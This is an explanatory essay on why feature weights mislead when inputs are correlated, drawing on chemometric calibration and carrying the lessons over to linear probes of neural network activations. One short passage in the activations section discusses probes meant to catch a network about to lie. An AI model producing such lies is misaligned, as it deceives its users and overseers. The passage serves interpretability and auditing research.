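# Feature attribution with highly correlated inputs: lessons from chemometrics for interpreting neural networks

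## What does it mean for an input to matter, and why are spectra a hard case?

Feature attribution gives each input of a predictive model a score for its part in the model's output or performance. A bank might use such scores to explain why its model refused a loan, and a biologist might use them to choose which genes to study next. The scores become hard to interpret when the inputs are strongly correlated, because many different weightings of the inputs then predict about equally well. Good predictions therefore don't show that a model relies on the right inputs.

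Chemometrics, the statistical analysis of chemical measurements, has dealt with highly correlated inputs since it became a separate branch of chemistry in the early 1970s. Its best-known task is to estimate how much of a substance a sample contains from how much light it absorbs at hundreds of neighbouring wavelengths. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks face a similar problem, with the network's internal values in place of the light measurements.

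### One hundred samples, 701 wavelengths

In 1997 the chemist John Kalivas published measurements of 100 wheat samples with known protein and moisture content. According to OHPL R Documentation's *The wheat dataset*, the data give each sample's reflection of near-infrared light at 701 wavelengths, from 1100 to 2500 nanometres in steps of 2. To replace a slow laboratory analysis with a quick scan, a chemist needs a calibration model, which is a formula that predicts a chemical property, here protein content, from an instrument's readings. In this example, protein is the analyte, the substance the chemist wants to measure. Water is an interferent, a source of variation that overlaps with the analyte's signal.

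Each reading is an absorbance. For reflected light it equals log₁₀(1/R), where R is the fraction of the light that comes back. Chemists take the logarithm because absorbance is proportional to concentration under the Beer–Lambert law, A = εcl, where A is the absorbance, c is the concentration, l is the distance the light travels through the sample, and ε is a constant that depends on the substance and the wavelength.

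Near-infrared absorption comes from vibrating chemical bonds, mainly those between hydrogen and carbon, oxygen, nitrogen or sulphur (Pellicorio, Colombo and Papetti, 2026, *Applications of NIR Spectroscopy and Chemometrics for Food Authentication and Safety*). The fundamental absorptions of these bonds are at longer wavelengths, in the mid-infrared. The near-infrared contains only weaker overtones (higher harmonics of one vibration) and combination bands (two vibrations at once), which are broad and overlap. Water absorbs near 1450 nanometres and at 1900 to 1950, and the nitrogen–hydrogen bonds in protein absorb at 2050 to 2180. But protein, starch and fat all contain carbon–hydrogen bonds, so few parts of a wheat spectrum reflect only one substance.

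Where several substances absorb, their absorbances add. Let X be a table with one row for each of the 100 samples and one column for each of the 701 wavelengths. The additive mixture model is then

X = CK + E

The table C holds the concentrations, with a row for each sample and a column for each substance. K holds the absorbance that one unit of each substance produces at each wavelength, so each row of K is the spectrum of a pure substance. E holds the measurement noise and whatever the linear law leaves out. In ground grain, the departure from the linear law can be large because particles scatter the light and disturb the proportion between absorbance and concentration. The absorbance at any one wavelength is the protein content times protein's unit absorbance there, plus the water content times water's unit absorbance there, and so on for the other substances, plus an error.

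The model also shows why neighbouring wavelengths are almost copies of each other. A chemist can learn different things about the samples from two wavelengths only if the substances contribute to them in different proportions, and a step of 2 nanometres hardly changes the proportions. In a bell-shaped band 100 nanometres wide at half its height, the absorbance changes by less than 3% of the peak height over that step, even where the band is steepest. The columns of K for 1700 and 1702 nanometres are therefore nearly identical, and so are the corresponding columns of X, apart from noise.

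Distant wavelengths are also correlated. Both water bands, for example, grow when a sample is wetter. If only five substances vary from sample to sample, five well-chosen wavelengths determine the other 696 up to noise. *Introduction to multivariate calibration in analytical chemistry* (Brereton, 2000) works through a laboratory case with 25 mixtures of ten polyaromatic hydrocarbons. The instrument recorded 131 wavelengths, but ten compounds can produce only ten independent patterns across them. Strong linear correlation among inputs, so that some nearly determine others, is called collinearity.

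### Predicting a cause from its effects

A linear calibration model multiplies each reading by a weight and adds up the results (usually with a constant):

predicted concentration = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₇₀₁x₇₀₁

The list of weights b is the regression vector. In the mixture model, as in nature, concentrations produce absorbances. The calibration model uses b to infer in the opposite direction, from absorbances back to the concentration that caused them. For this reason, b is not a map of where protein absorbs, with large weights at the protein bands and zeros elsewhere.

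Chemists model in the inverse direction for a practical reason. Olivieri, Faber and colleagues (2006) point out in *Uncertainty estimation and figures of merit for multivariate calibration* that a model in the physical direction requires the spectrum of every substance that contributes to the signal. Nobody has a full list of those substances for petroleum or biological material. An inverse model needs only the analyte's concentration in the calibration samples, so the interferents don't have to be identified.

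Interferents still shape the weights. Olivieri and colleagues give an example with two wavelengths. One unit of the analyte adds 2.5 to the first reading and 4.2 to the second, while one unit of the interferent adds 2.8 and 1.1. Good weights are −0.12 and 0.31. A unit of analyte then contributes 2.5 × (−0.12) + 4.2 × 0.31, which is about 1, and a unit of interferent contributes 2.8 × (−0.12) + 1.1 × 0.31, which is about 0. The model's output therefore measures the analyte with almost no effect from the interferent, even though the first weight is negative and more analyte raises the first reading.

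Real data look the same. When Brereton predicted one of his ten compounds, pyrene, from the single wavelength 336 nanometres, the typical error was 23.3% of the mean concentration. With four wavelengths it fell to 9.34%. The model that achieved this has a weight of +7.5 at 335 nanometres and −6.1 at 341. Nobody would conclude that pyrene's absorption reverses within six nanometres. (Weights can also swing for a less respectable reason, because noise decides between inputs that are nearly interchangeable.)

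### Function, information and cause

Whether the reading at 341 nanometres "matters" for pyrene depends on what "matters" means. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines each meaning by what would make an input irrelevant. Three of these definitions are enough to sort most disputes about correlated inputs.

An input is functionally irrelevant if changing it, with all other inputs fixed, never changes the model's output. For a linear calibration model, this means its weight is exactly zero. The definition depends only on the model's formula, not on the wheat or on which combinations of readings ever occur.

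Informational relevance is a property of the data, and it can be marginal or conditional. An input is marginally irrelevant if it is statistically independent of the target, and conditionally irrelevant if it adds no information about the target once all the other inputs are known. Collinear inputs can be marginally relevant but conditionally irrelevant. Raskutti and colleagues give an example with two identical inputs, x₁ = x₂, and a target equal to ½x₁ + ½x₂. Each input alone predicts the target perfectly, so neither adds anything once the other is known. The formula ½x₁ + ½x₂ depends on both inputs, but the formula x₂ gives the same predictions for every case that can occur without depending on x₁. Similarly, many wavelengths in a spectrum carry information about protein, but hardly any carry information that their neighbours lack, except by helping to average out some noise.

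Raskutti and colleagues call an input causally irrelevant if setting it to another value by intervention would leave the target unchanged. Taken literally, this makes every wavelength irrelevant, because changing the detector's reading does not change the protein in the grain. In spectra, causation runs from concentration to absorbance, so it is more useful to call a wavelength causal for an analyte if the analyte itself absorbs there, meaning that the analyte's entry in K at that wavelength is not zero.

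Even this convention is sometimes hard to apply. *Using near infrared measurements to evaluate NaCl and KCl in water* explains that table salt and potassium chloride have no absorption features of their own in the near-infrared. Dissolving them still weakens the water bands, because it leaves less water in a given volume. Adding salt therefore changes the reading at wavelengths where salt does not absorb. A chemist could build a working salt meter on this effect, but it would fail as soon as something else displaced the water.

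In milk, an infrared signal can carry information about a fatty acid without being caused by that acid specifically. Eskildsen, Næs and colleagues (2021), in *Cage of covariance in calibration modeling*, studied 890 milk samples from individual cows and built a separate infrared calibration model for each of twelve fatty acids. They kept only acids for which the model explained at least 60% of the variation, so all twelve models worked by the usual standard. But the acids have almost identical spectra, and it is very hard to isolate the signal of a single acid in something as complex as milk. The models can instead use total fat, because milk with more fat generally has more of each acid.

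Suppose one acid makes up 30% of the fat in the calibration samples. A model that measures total fat and multiplies by 0.3 will predict that acid well. Its inputs matter functionally and carry real information. If a breeder then selects cows whose milk has the same total fat, but with the acid making up only 25% of it, the readings will hardly change and the model will still predict 30%. Tests on ordinary milk would not reveal this fault, because the correlation holds there. Eskildsen and colleagues likewise point out that predictions that depend on one another are useless to a breeding programme that aims to change the ratio between two acids.

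Raskutti and colleagues prove that an input's marginal association and causal effect coincide when an experimenter assigns the input's values at random. Chemists can do the equivalent by controlling the analyte instead of the input. If they mix samples from pure ingredients so that the analyte varies independently of everything else, the absorbance at a wavelength will correlate with the analyte (chance aside) only if the analyte changes it. They don't have this control over natural samples such as wheat or milk.

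Attribution methods inherit these ambiguities because each has a notion of relevance built into it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then scored these four inputs and body mass index, which the model never received. They used two versions of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a total among the players who produced it. The version that breaks the correlations between inputs gave body mass index a score of zero. The version that preserves them gave it a nonzero score, because body mass index carries information about waist circumference and the other inputs. Either score can be appropriate, depending on the question. An applicant who wants to know what to change to get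 a loan needs the first, functional kind, while someone checking whether a model relies on a forbidden attribute through its correlates may prefer the second, informational kind. Neither version shows whether body mass index affects survival.

### From wavelengths to activations

An activation is a number that a neural network computes between its input and its output, such as one neuron's output for a given input. One layer of a large language model produces thousands of activations for each word or word fragment. These are correlated for much the same reason wavelengths are. They all derive from the same text, and one property of the text can affect many of them at once.

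To find out whether a network represents some property, such as whether a statement is true, researchers often train a probe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a probe as a simple model that learns to predict a concept from a network's activations, using examples labelled by people. A linear probe has the same form as a calibration model, with activations in place of wavelengths and the concept in place of the concentration. As with calibration, it is tempting to misread the weights, here by taking large ones to show where the network stores the concept.

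An auditor, though, is dealing with two models, the probe and the network, and functional relevance means something different for each. Changing an activation with a large weight will change the probe's output by construction, so the auditor learns little from that. The auditor wants to know whether it would change the network's output. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to that output, and that having so many activations makes spurious correlations more likely. They recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervention, that is, by deliberately changing an activation and observing what the network does. This gives the auditor an advantage over the chemist, because an activation feeds into everything the network computes afterwards, whereas changing a detector reading does nothing to the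 wheat.

The distinction matters in practice when the concept is deception. Some parts of a network may become active because the text describes a lie, and others because the network is about to produce one. Sharkey and colleagues expect methods to struggle to tell the two apart, though they think a correlational method that flags both could still help an auditor catch a network that is about to lie. Such a method may be good enough to raise an alarm, but it provides only weak evidence about which part of the network to remove or repair.

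A chemist who doubts a regression vector can buy pure pyrene, record its spectrum and see where it absorbs. Auditors have no comparable reference for most concepts in a language model, and networks may solve a problem in ways that no person would think to look for. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face using Fourier transforms, a method researchers recognised only after analysing the network's internal workings.

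## Why do a model's weights become unstable when its inputs are correlated?

Suppose two chemists each scan 100 wheat samples from the same harvest and fit a calibration model for protein. Their models may predict equally well but have very different regression vectors. Some difference is unavoidable because estimates from noisy data vary from one set of samples to the next. Collinearity makes the difference much larger, and we can use the algebra of least squares to calculate by how much.

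### The variance of a least-squares weight

Least squares chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and measured values. If y lists the measured protein contents, and both y and the columns of X have mean zero, the solution is

b = (X′X)⁻¹X′y

Assume that the target really is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, y = Xβ + ε, and that the noise values are independent with variance σ². Substituting this for y gives

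b = β + (X′X)⁻¹X′ε

The weights are therefore right on average, and all their error comes from the second term. The covariance matrix of that error, with the variance of each weight on its diagonal, is

Cov(b) = (X′X)⁻¹X′(σ²I)X(X′X)⁻¹ = σ²(X′X)⁻¹

Collinearity acts through the inverse. To see how, put all inputs on the same scale, with variance one. X′X then equals nR, where n is the number of samples and R is the matrix of correlations between inputs. Any correlation matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors u₁, u₂ and so on, each with an eigenvalue λ that equals the variance of the data along that direction. Inverting R keeps the directions and replaces each λ by 1/λ, so

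Cov(b) = (σ²/n) Σ (1/λₖ) uₖuₖ′

The data determine the weights well in directions where the samples differ a lot and λ is large. In directions where the samples hardly differ, λ is close to zero and a little noise in the target causes a large error in the weights, just as a fitted slope is unreliable when all the points have nearly the same horizontal position.

The eigenvalues add up to the number of inputs, so if a few directions account for most of the variation, the others must have small eigenvalues. Spectra are an extreme case. Once the mean is subtracted, 100 wheat samples can vary in at most 99 directions, so at least 602 of the 701 eigenvalues are exactly zero and the inverse doesn't exist. As Hastie (2020) explains in *Ridge Regularization*, a model with more inputs than samples has infinitely many least-squares solutions, all of which fit the calibration data perfectly.

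For a single input, the formula becomes simpler:

variance of a weight = (σ²/n) × 1/(1 − q)

Here q is the share of the input's variance that the other inputs can predict. The factor 1/(1 − q) is the variance inflation factor. It equals 1 for an input that is uncorrelated with the rest, and by a common rule of thumb a value above 10 signals severe collinearity. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, derive the factor without assuming that a true linear formula exists. In that case it gives a lower bound on the variance of the weights, because the weights also vary with which inputs end up in the sample.

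### Two inputs with a correlation of 0.99

With 100 samples, a noise variance of one and two standardised, uncorrelated inputs, each weight has a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.10. If the inputs' correlation is 0.99, each accounts for 0.99², or about 98%, of the other's variance. The variance inflation factor is 1/(1 − 0.9801), about 50, and the standard error rises to about 0.71.

The extra error is in the difference between the two weights, not their sum. Along one eigenvector, both weights rise or fall together, and the eigenvalue is 1 + 0.99 = 1.99. Along the other, one weight rises as the other falls, and the eigenvalue is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The standard error of the sum of the weights is therefore √(2/(100 × 1.99)), or about 0.10, while that of their difference is √(2/(100 × 0.01)), or about 1.41.

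If both true weights are 0.5, one set of samples could easily produce estimates of 1.2 and −0.2, and another set −0.2 and 1.2. Both pairs add up to 1. Someone who ranked the inputs by weight would get opposite rankings from the two sets, and would wrongly conclude each time that one input lowers the target. It would take about 5,000 samples to bring the standard error back down to 0.10.

### Why predictions survive, and when they don't

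The prediction of the two-input model can be written as

½(b₁ + b₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(b₁ − b₂)(x₁ − x₂)

The poorly determined difference between the weights multiplies half the difference between the inputs, and the inputs' difference has a standard deviation of only 0.14. An error of 1.41 in the weight difference therefore shifts a typical prediction by about 0.10, no more than the error in the well-determined sum does. The same holds for any number of inputs, because the variance of the weights along a direction is proportional to 1/λ, while its contribution to the squared prediction error is multiplied by λ, so the two factors cancel. On samples like those used for calibration, each additional weight adds σ²/n to the average squared error, however strongly the inputs are correlated. Sharma and colleagues call the weak directions "soft modes", a term from physics for motions that can be large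 but take little energy.

With few samples, even a variance of σ²/n per weight can be too large. *Regression with Highly Correlated Predictors* notes that dropping one of two correlated inputs may then improve predictions, but can also remove an input that an explanatory model needs.

Chemists know that a model can predict well even when its weights can't be interpreted. The guide *Selection of a multivariate calibration method* calls this "what might seem a statistical paradox". It still recommends ordinary regression on a few selected wavelengths, as long as the relationship is linear and new samples stay within the range of the calibration samples.

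The second condition is easy to violate without noticing. In the two-input example, the prediction has a standard error of 0.10 when both inputs are 1, but 1.41 when one is 1 and the other is −1. Neither input value is unusual on its own, but the combination almost never occurred in calibration. Similarly, a wheat sample with an ordinary protein content can contain a substance that was absent from all the calibration samples and that changes the usual proportions between wavelengths.

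Ecologists face this problem when they predict the effects of climate change. In *Collinearity*, Dormann, Elith and colleagues give the example of a plant whose growth depends only on rainfall, in a region where rainfall and temperature are correlated. A model may attribute part of the effect to temperature. If the climate then warms while rainfall stays the same, the model predicts a change in growth that won't happen. In simulations, they fitted models to collinear data and tested them on data with different correlations, including none. Every method they tried predicted worse when the correlations changed, and the distortion became severe once correlations reached about 0.7. With two inputs, that corresponds to a variance inflation factor of about 2, far below the usual warning level of 10.

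### Oscillating weights without overfitting

The variance falls as n grows, so Sharma and colleagues tested whether a model fitted to thousands of samples has readable weights. They used two large data sets from physics. The first task is to predict the temperature below which each of 21,263 superconductors loses its electrical resistance. The 81 inputs are the number of elements in the material and ten summary statistics, such as the mean and the range, for each of eight properties of those elements. The second task is to predict how far each of 40,000 particles in a simulated glass-forming liquid will move. The 60 inputs are six properties of the particle's surroundings, each averaged over ten different distances.

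With ten samples per input, the weights were unstable, as the variance formula predicts. Across 500 resampled data sets, their standard deviations were often at least as large as their averages. With 200 samples per input, the spread shrank considerably. The superconductor model explained 73.8% of the variation in the data used for fitting and 73.5% in new data, while the glass model explained 74.1% and 73.9%. These gaps are so small that there was practically no overfitting.

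But the average weights hardly changed, and their signs still varied from one input to the next. For example, the mean and geometric mean of the atomic mass are strongly correlated, and both correlate with the superconducting temperature in the same direction, but their weights had opposite signs. The weighted mean of the atomic radius had one of the largest weights, although the other inputs predict it so well that its variance inflation factor is around 10,000.

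This pattern can arise without noise. With a standardised target, the least-squares weights are b = R⁻¹g, where g lists each input's correlation with the target. Suppose again that two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, and that their correlations with the target are 0.60 and 0.55. The formula gives weights of +2.79 and −2.21, even with unlimited data. Dividing by the small eigenvalue, 0.01, turns the modest but real difference between 0.60 and 0.55 into two large weights of opposite sign.

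When inputs have a natural order, as wavelengths do, and the correlation between them declines steadily with distance, the eigenvectors look like waves that get shorter as the eigenvalues get smaller. Least squares amplifies the shortest waves most, which gives the regression vector a sawtooth shape. Sharma and colleagues found increasingly wavy eigenvectors at smaller eigenvalues in both of their data sets.

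Some chemists take a jagged regression vector as a sign of overfitting, so they may sometimes reject a sound model. Refitting the model to new samples is a better check, because the jagged pattern will return if it comes from the correlations rather than from noise.

A good calibration model can also give similar inputs opposite weights to cancel an interferent, as in Olivieri's two-wavelength example. Sharma and colleagues call such weights physically inconsistent on the grounds that similar inputs should have similar weights, but that rule is too strict for calibration models.

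### Ridge regression

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, scaled by a number α. This changes the solution from R⁻¹g to (R + αI)⁻¹g, which adds α to every eigenvalue of R. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the least-squares weights are multiplied by λ/(λ + α). In the two-input example with α = 0.1, the weights keep 95% of their least-squares value along the strong direction and only 9% along the weak one.

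*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) separates the resulting error into squared bias and variance. With the scaling used here, the expected squared error along direction k is

[α/(λₖ + α)]² θₖ² + (σ²/n) λₖ/(λₖ + α)²

where θₖ is the true weight vector's component along that direction. A larger penalty increases the first term, the squared bias, and reduces the second, the variance.

Suppose the true weights in the two-input example are 1 and 0. With α = 0.1, ridge gives 0.52 and 0.43 on average, with a standard error of 0.08 instead of 0.71. If both true weights are 0.5, it gives 0.48 and 0.48. The weights are much more precise, but they look nearly the same in both cases. Ridge tends to spread weight evenly because it penalises the sum of squared weights, which is smaller for 0.5 and 0.5 than for 1 and 0. Hastie points out that two identical inputs get identical ridge weights.

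The bias that ridge regression introduces is often worth accepting. Hastie simulated 100 samples with 54 inputs and found that the least-squares weights were unbiased but varied widely, while ridge weights with a well-chosen penalty were much closer to the true weights and predicted better.

In the superconductor and glass data, a penalty of α = 0.1 greatly reduced the spread of the weights and removed most of the oscillation. The signs of the weights then mostly matched the sign of each input's own correlation with the target. The formula implies this because it reduces to b ≈ g/α when α is very large. As the penalty grows, the weights reflect less of what each input adds to the others and more of its own correlation with the target, which a chemist could calculate without fitting a model.

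Sharma and colleagues prove that the ridge version of the variance inflation factor cannot exceed 1/(4α), so α = 0.025 is enough to keep it at or below 10. In their two physics data sets and five others, on subjects from wine quality to online news, the factor came close to this limit over a wide range of penalties.

Researchers usually choose the α that predicts best on held-out samples (cross-validation), but accuracy may barely depend on α. *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the glass problem, described each particle's surroundings with a different set of inputs, 276 in all. Accuracy stayed almost constant while α varied over several orders of magnitude, but the relative sizes and signs of the weights changed chaotically. The weights stabilized only once α reached about 0.1, where accuracy was starting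 to fall. The researchers chose that value to keep the weights stable, although it lowered the correlation between predicted and actual movement from 0.87 to 0.85.

In the two-input example, held-out samples give little guidance for choosing the penalty. When the true weights are 1 and 0, a penalty of 0.1 cuts the larger weight almost in half, but the resulting bias shifts a typical prediction by only 0.08, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the penalty by stability can also mislead, because the stable weights of 0.52 and 0.43 are still far from the true values. Sharma and colleagues (2026) conclude that there is no fundamental reason to prefer one value of α for interpreting weights.

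### Principal component regression and partial least squares

Principal component regression removes weak directions instead of shrinking them. De Maesschalck, Estienne and colleagues describe the procedure in *The development of calibration models for spectroscopic data using principal component regression*. The chemist subtracts the mean at each wavelength and finds the principal components, the eigenvectors along which the spectra vary. A sample's score on a component is its position along that direction. The chemist keeps the few components with the largest eigenvalues and discards the rest as noise. An ordinary regression of concentration on the remaining scores is stable because the scores are uncorrelated. For a new sample, the chemist calculates its scores on the same components and applies the regression.

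The components are latent variables, each a weighted combination of the original inputs that represents a shared pattern. The model either keeps a component at its full least-squares value or drops it entirely. This all-or-nothing rule can be inefficient. When *A semi-automatic method to guide the choice of ridge parameter* (2012) compared the methods at equal variance in simulations, ridge usually had less bias in three of four scenarios.

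A more serious risk is that the directions with the most variation may have little to do with the target. In ground grain, the largest component may reflect how particles scatter light. In the 2025 glass study, how far particles moved was almost unrelated to the largest component and most strongly correlated with the second largest. *Local shrinkage rules, Levy processes, and regularized regression* (2010) includes a simulated data set in which the twelfth component was the most important. Principal component regression and ridge both shrank it nearly to zero, while partial least squares could preserve such components.

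Partial least squares (PLS) uses the target to choose its latent variables. It first weights each input by its covariance with the target, X′y, and sums the results to give each sample a score. It then regresses the target on this score, subtracts from the inputs the variation that the score explains, and repeats the procedure on the remainder. After a chosen number of rounds, the latent variables combine into a single regression vector. According to *Deep Learning Partial Least Squares* (2021), PLS typically needs about half as many components as principal component regression for the same overall shrinkage. With the same number of components, PLS has less bias and more variance.

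*A unified framework for the study of the PLS estimator's properties* (2014) shows that PLS can enlarge the least-squares weights along some directions or even reverse their sign. Ridge and principal component regression never enlarge them. Foschi (2025) proves in *The geometry of PLS shrinkages* that the weight along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue never keeps its full least-squares value, but that the target values determine which other directions shrink or expand. Noise in the target therefore makes the amount of shrinkage noisy too. There is still no general formula for the variance of PLS weights comparable to σ²(X′X)⁻¹ for least squares, only an approximation for large samples.

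Eskildsen and colleagues explain that each round of subtraction lowers the data's signal-to-noise ratio, so later latent variables are less certain. If the chemist stops early to avoid them, the regression vector may not yet cancel all the interferents, and the predicted concentration will then be biased by those other substances.

The table compares the methods on the two-input example, with α = 0.1 for ridge and one latent variable for the component methods. With two latent variables, both component methods would return the least-squares weights.

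| Method | Average weights if the truth is 1 and 0 | Average weights if the truth is 0.5 and 0.5 | Standard error of each weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Ridge | 0.52 and 0.43 | 0.48 and 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Principal component regression | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.05 |
| PLS | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.05 |

With 100 samples, an analyst couldn't tell the two cases apart using any of these methods. Least squares gives different average weights in the two cases, but the difference is too small to detect through the noise. The other methods reduce the noise but also remove nearly all of the difference. Their small standard errors are therefore easy to misread, because they measure how much a weight would vary from one set of samples to another, not its bias.

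Equal weights can still help show which inputs share a pattern. Burnham, MacGregor and Viveros (2001), in *Interpretation of regression coefficients under a latent variable regression model*, consider data in which inputs and target depend on the same few latent variables, as absorbances and concentrations both depend on what is in the sample. Such a model has no true regression vector, so an analyst first has to define what the weights should mean. In a simple case, they found that the relative sizes of PLS weights tend to reflect how strongly each input depends on the latent variables. Least-squares weights also reflect how noisy each input is. An analyst who wants to know which wavelengths share a pattern related to protein may therefore learn more from PLS, even though it cannot single out one wavelength among near-copies.

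The choice of method often matters little for prediction. *Performance of binary prediction models in high-correlation low-dimensional settings* found similar accuracy across a range of methods in simulations, although methods that select only a few inputs, such as the lasso, made less stable selections when collinearity was high. Dormann and colleagues argue that no statistical method can separate the effects of collinear inputs without knowledge of the underlying mechanism.

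Another option is to collect data in which the inputs are less correlated. In the two-input example, lowering the correlation from 0.99 to 0.5 reduces the variance inflation factor from 50 to 1.3 with the same number of samples. A chemist can reduce the correlation between distant wavelengths by mixing ingredients in unusual proportions, but readings at neighbouring wavelengths will stay almost identical in any mixture.

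## Why can an input unrelated to the target get a large weight?

More samples make the weights of collinear inputs more precise, but an input with no association with the target can still get a large weight, with the same sign in every set of samples. This misleading weight has a different cause from instability, and it remains even with unlimited data.

### Subtracting the interferent

Suppose an instrument takes two readings of each sample. The first responds to the analyte and to an interferent, and the second responds only to the interferent:

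x₁ = analyte + interferent

x₂ = interferent

Suppose the first reading, x₁, is the sum of the analyte and the interferent, and the second, x₂, is the interferent alone. The analyte and the interferent are independent, each with mean zero and variance one. The analyte equals x₁ − x₂, so the perfect calibration model has weights 1 and −1. The second reading's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, although the second reading is uncorrelated with the analyte.

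Least squares finds the same weights. The readings have variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1, and their covariances with the analyte are 1 and 0. Multiplying the inverse of the first table by the second gives

b = [2 1; 1 1]⁻¹ (1, 0)′ = [1 −1; −1 2] (1, 0)′ = (1, −1)′

This calculation doesn't depend on the number of samples. If the noise in the laboratory's measurements of the analyte has a variance of one, the second weight has a standard error of about 0.14 with 100 samples. The weight is then about seven standard errors from zero, so the input will appear important in any significance test. The collinearity is mild, with a variance inflation factor of 2.

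x₂ is a suppressor variable, an input that has no association with the target but improves prediction by cancelling unwanted variation in another input. On its own, x₂ explains none of the variation in the analyte and x₁ explains half, but together they explain all of it. If x₁ reads 3, the sample could contain 3 units of analyte and no interferent, or 1 unit of analyte and 2 of interferent, and x₂ distinguishes the two cases. x₂ is therefore marginally irrelevant but conditionally relevant. Two identical inputs that predict the target are the opposite case, because each is informative on its own but adds nothing once the other is known.

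Suppressors are easy to confuse with confounders. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them by their causal structure. A confounder influences both the target and another input, so it correlates with the target, and a model that relies on it can fail where that correlation is absent. A suppressor influences the other input but not the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need a patient's age to determine whether a reading is high.

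A suppressor's weight can even be the largest in the model. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which a classifier separates two experimental conditions using two channels of brain data. Only the first channel's average differs between the conditions. Because noise in the two channels is correlated, the optimal classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone. Both weights are positive, so an analyst can't recognise a suppressor by the sign of its weight.

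### The net analyte signal

Chemists explain these weights geometrically. The analyte's spectrum s, its absorbance per unit of concentration at each wavelength, is the sum of two parts. The first is the combination of the interferents' spectra that matches s most closely. The second, called the net analyte signal and written s*, is what remains. It is orthogonal to every interferent's spectrum, meaning that multiplying s* by that spectrum at each wavelength and adding up the products gives zero. Only s* is useful for measuring the analyte, because some mixture of interferents could produce the first part equally well.

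To see how it leads to the regression vector, write a sample's spectrum as r = cs + interferents, where c is the analyte's concentration. Multiplying by s* removes the interferents and leaves

s*·r = c(s*·s) = c‖s*‖²

where ‖s*‖ is the length of s*. Dividing by ‖s*‖² gives the concentration, so the weights are

b = s*/‖s*‖²

*Net Analyte Signal Calculation in Multivariate Calibration* (Lorber, Faber and Kowalski, 1997) derives this identity and shows how to calculate the net analyte signal when the chemist knows only the analyte's concentrations.

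In the two-wavelength example from Olivieri and colleagues, the analyte's spectrum is (2.5, 4.2) and the interferent's is (2.8, 1.1). Scaling the interferent's spectrum by 1.28 brings it as close as possible to the analyte's, at (3.60, 1.41). Subtracting this from the analyte's spectrum leaves (−1.10, 2.79), and dividing that remainder by its squared length, 8.97, gives the earlier weights, −0.12 and 0.31.

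A peak in a regression vector therefore marks a wavelength that helps separate the analyte from the other substances in the calibration samples. It may or may not be one of the analyte's absorption bands. The regression vector has the shape of the analyte's pure spectrum only if no interferent's spectrum overlaps with it. The regression vector changes when the interferents change, even though the analyte absorbs as before.

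Overlap can leave very little of a spectrum usable. *Exact presentation of multivariate calibration model as univariate calibration graph* (Faber, 2000) examines near-infrared spectra of ethanol in gasoline. Ethanol has a broad band between about 1430 and 1670 nanometres, where mixtures with different ethanol contents visibly differ, and its spectrum has a correlation of only about 0.4 with the spectra of gasoline and another additive. But the spectra of several substances can combine to resemble one that none of them resembles alone, and overlap left a net analyte signal with only 6.8% of the length of ethanol's spectrum. Faber notes that the remaining signal is hard to interpret chemically, and that its negative regions indicate wavelengths where the interferents contribute strongly.

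The usable share is even smaller for protein in wheat, which chemists consider an easy case for near-infrared calibration. Lorber and colleagues analysed 50 ground samples measured at six wavelengths, using 24 for calibration and 26 for testing. The net analyte signal ranged from 0 to about 2% of the total signal across samples. Some of the values are low because the calculation uses deviations from the mean, so a sample with average protein has hardly any protein signal. With one extreme outlier excluded, the typical prediction error was still only 0.29 percentage points of protein, not much more than the 0.2 points of error in the laboratory analysis itself.

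Seasholtz and Kowalski warned in 1990 that regression vectors offer limited chemical information, and Faber points out that their arguments apply equally to the net analyte signal, because it is proportional to the regression vector. Brown and Green repeated the warning in a 2009 paper on what limits the interpretation of regression vectors. A chemist can't safely conclude that a model measures protein because it has a large weight at a known protein band, or reject a model because it has a large weight elsewhere.

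### Measurement error changes the weights again

The formula b = s*/‖s*‖² assumes readings without error. Brown showed in 2004 that with measurement error, PLS, principal component regression and other inverse methods do not in general converge on the net analyte signal, however many samples the chemist collects.

Suppose each reading in the two-reading example has an independent error with a variance of 0.5. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ still removes the interferent completely, but the errors add up to a variance of 1. This equals the variance of the analyte, so the prediction is no better than always guessing the mean. With unlimited data, least squares gives x₁ a weight of 0.55 and x₂ a weight of −0.36, as do PLS and principal component regression with two latent variables. Each unit of interferent now raises the prediction by 0.18, but the mean squared error falls from 1 to 0.45. The best predictor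 leaves in some interference because removing all of it would add too much noise. Olivieri and colleagues count this as an advantage of inverse models, which predict significantly better when spectra are noisy.

For interpretation it is a further complication. If the interferent has variance k and the measurement error has variance v, then

b₂/b₁ = −k/(k + v)

With k = 1 and v = 0.5, the ratio is −0.67. In a harvest where the interferent's variance is ten times larger, the ratio is −0.95. The relative weights depend on how much the interferent varies among the calibration samples, as well as on the spectra of the two substances.

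Ridge regression has the same effect on the weights as measurement error, because both add a constant to the diagonal of the inputs' covariance matrix. A penalty of 0.5 on the error-free readings gives weights of 0.55 and −0.36. Shrinkage therefore makes the suppressor's weight smaller without removing it.

### From filter to pattern

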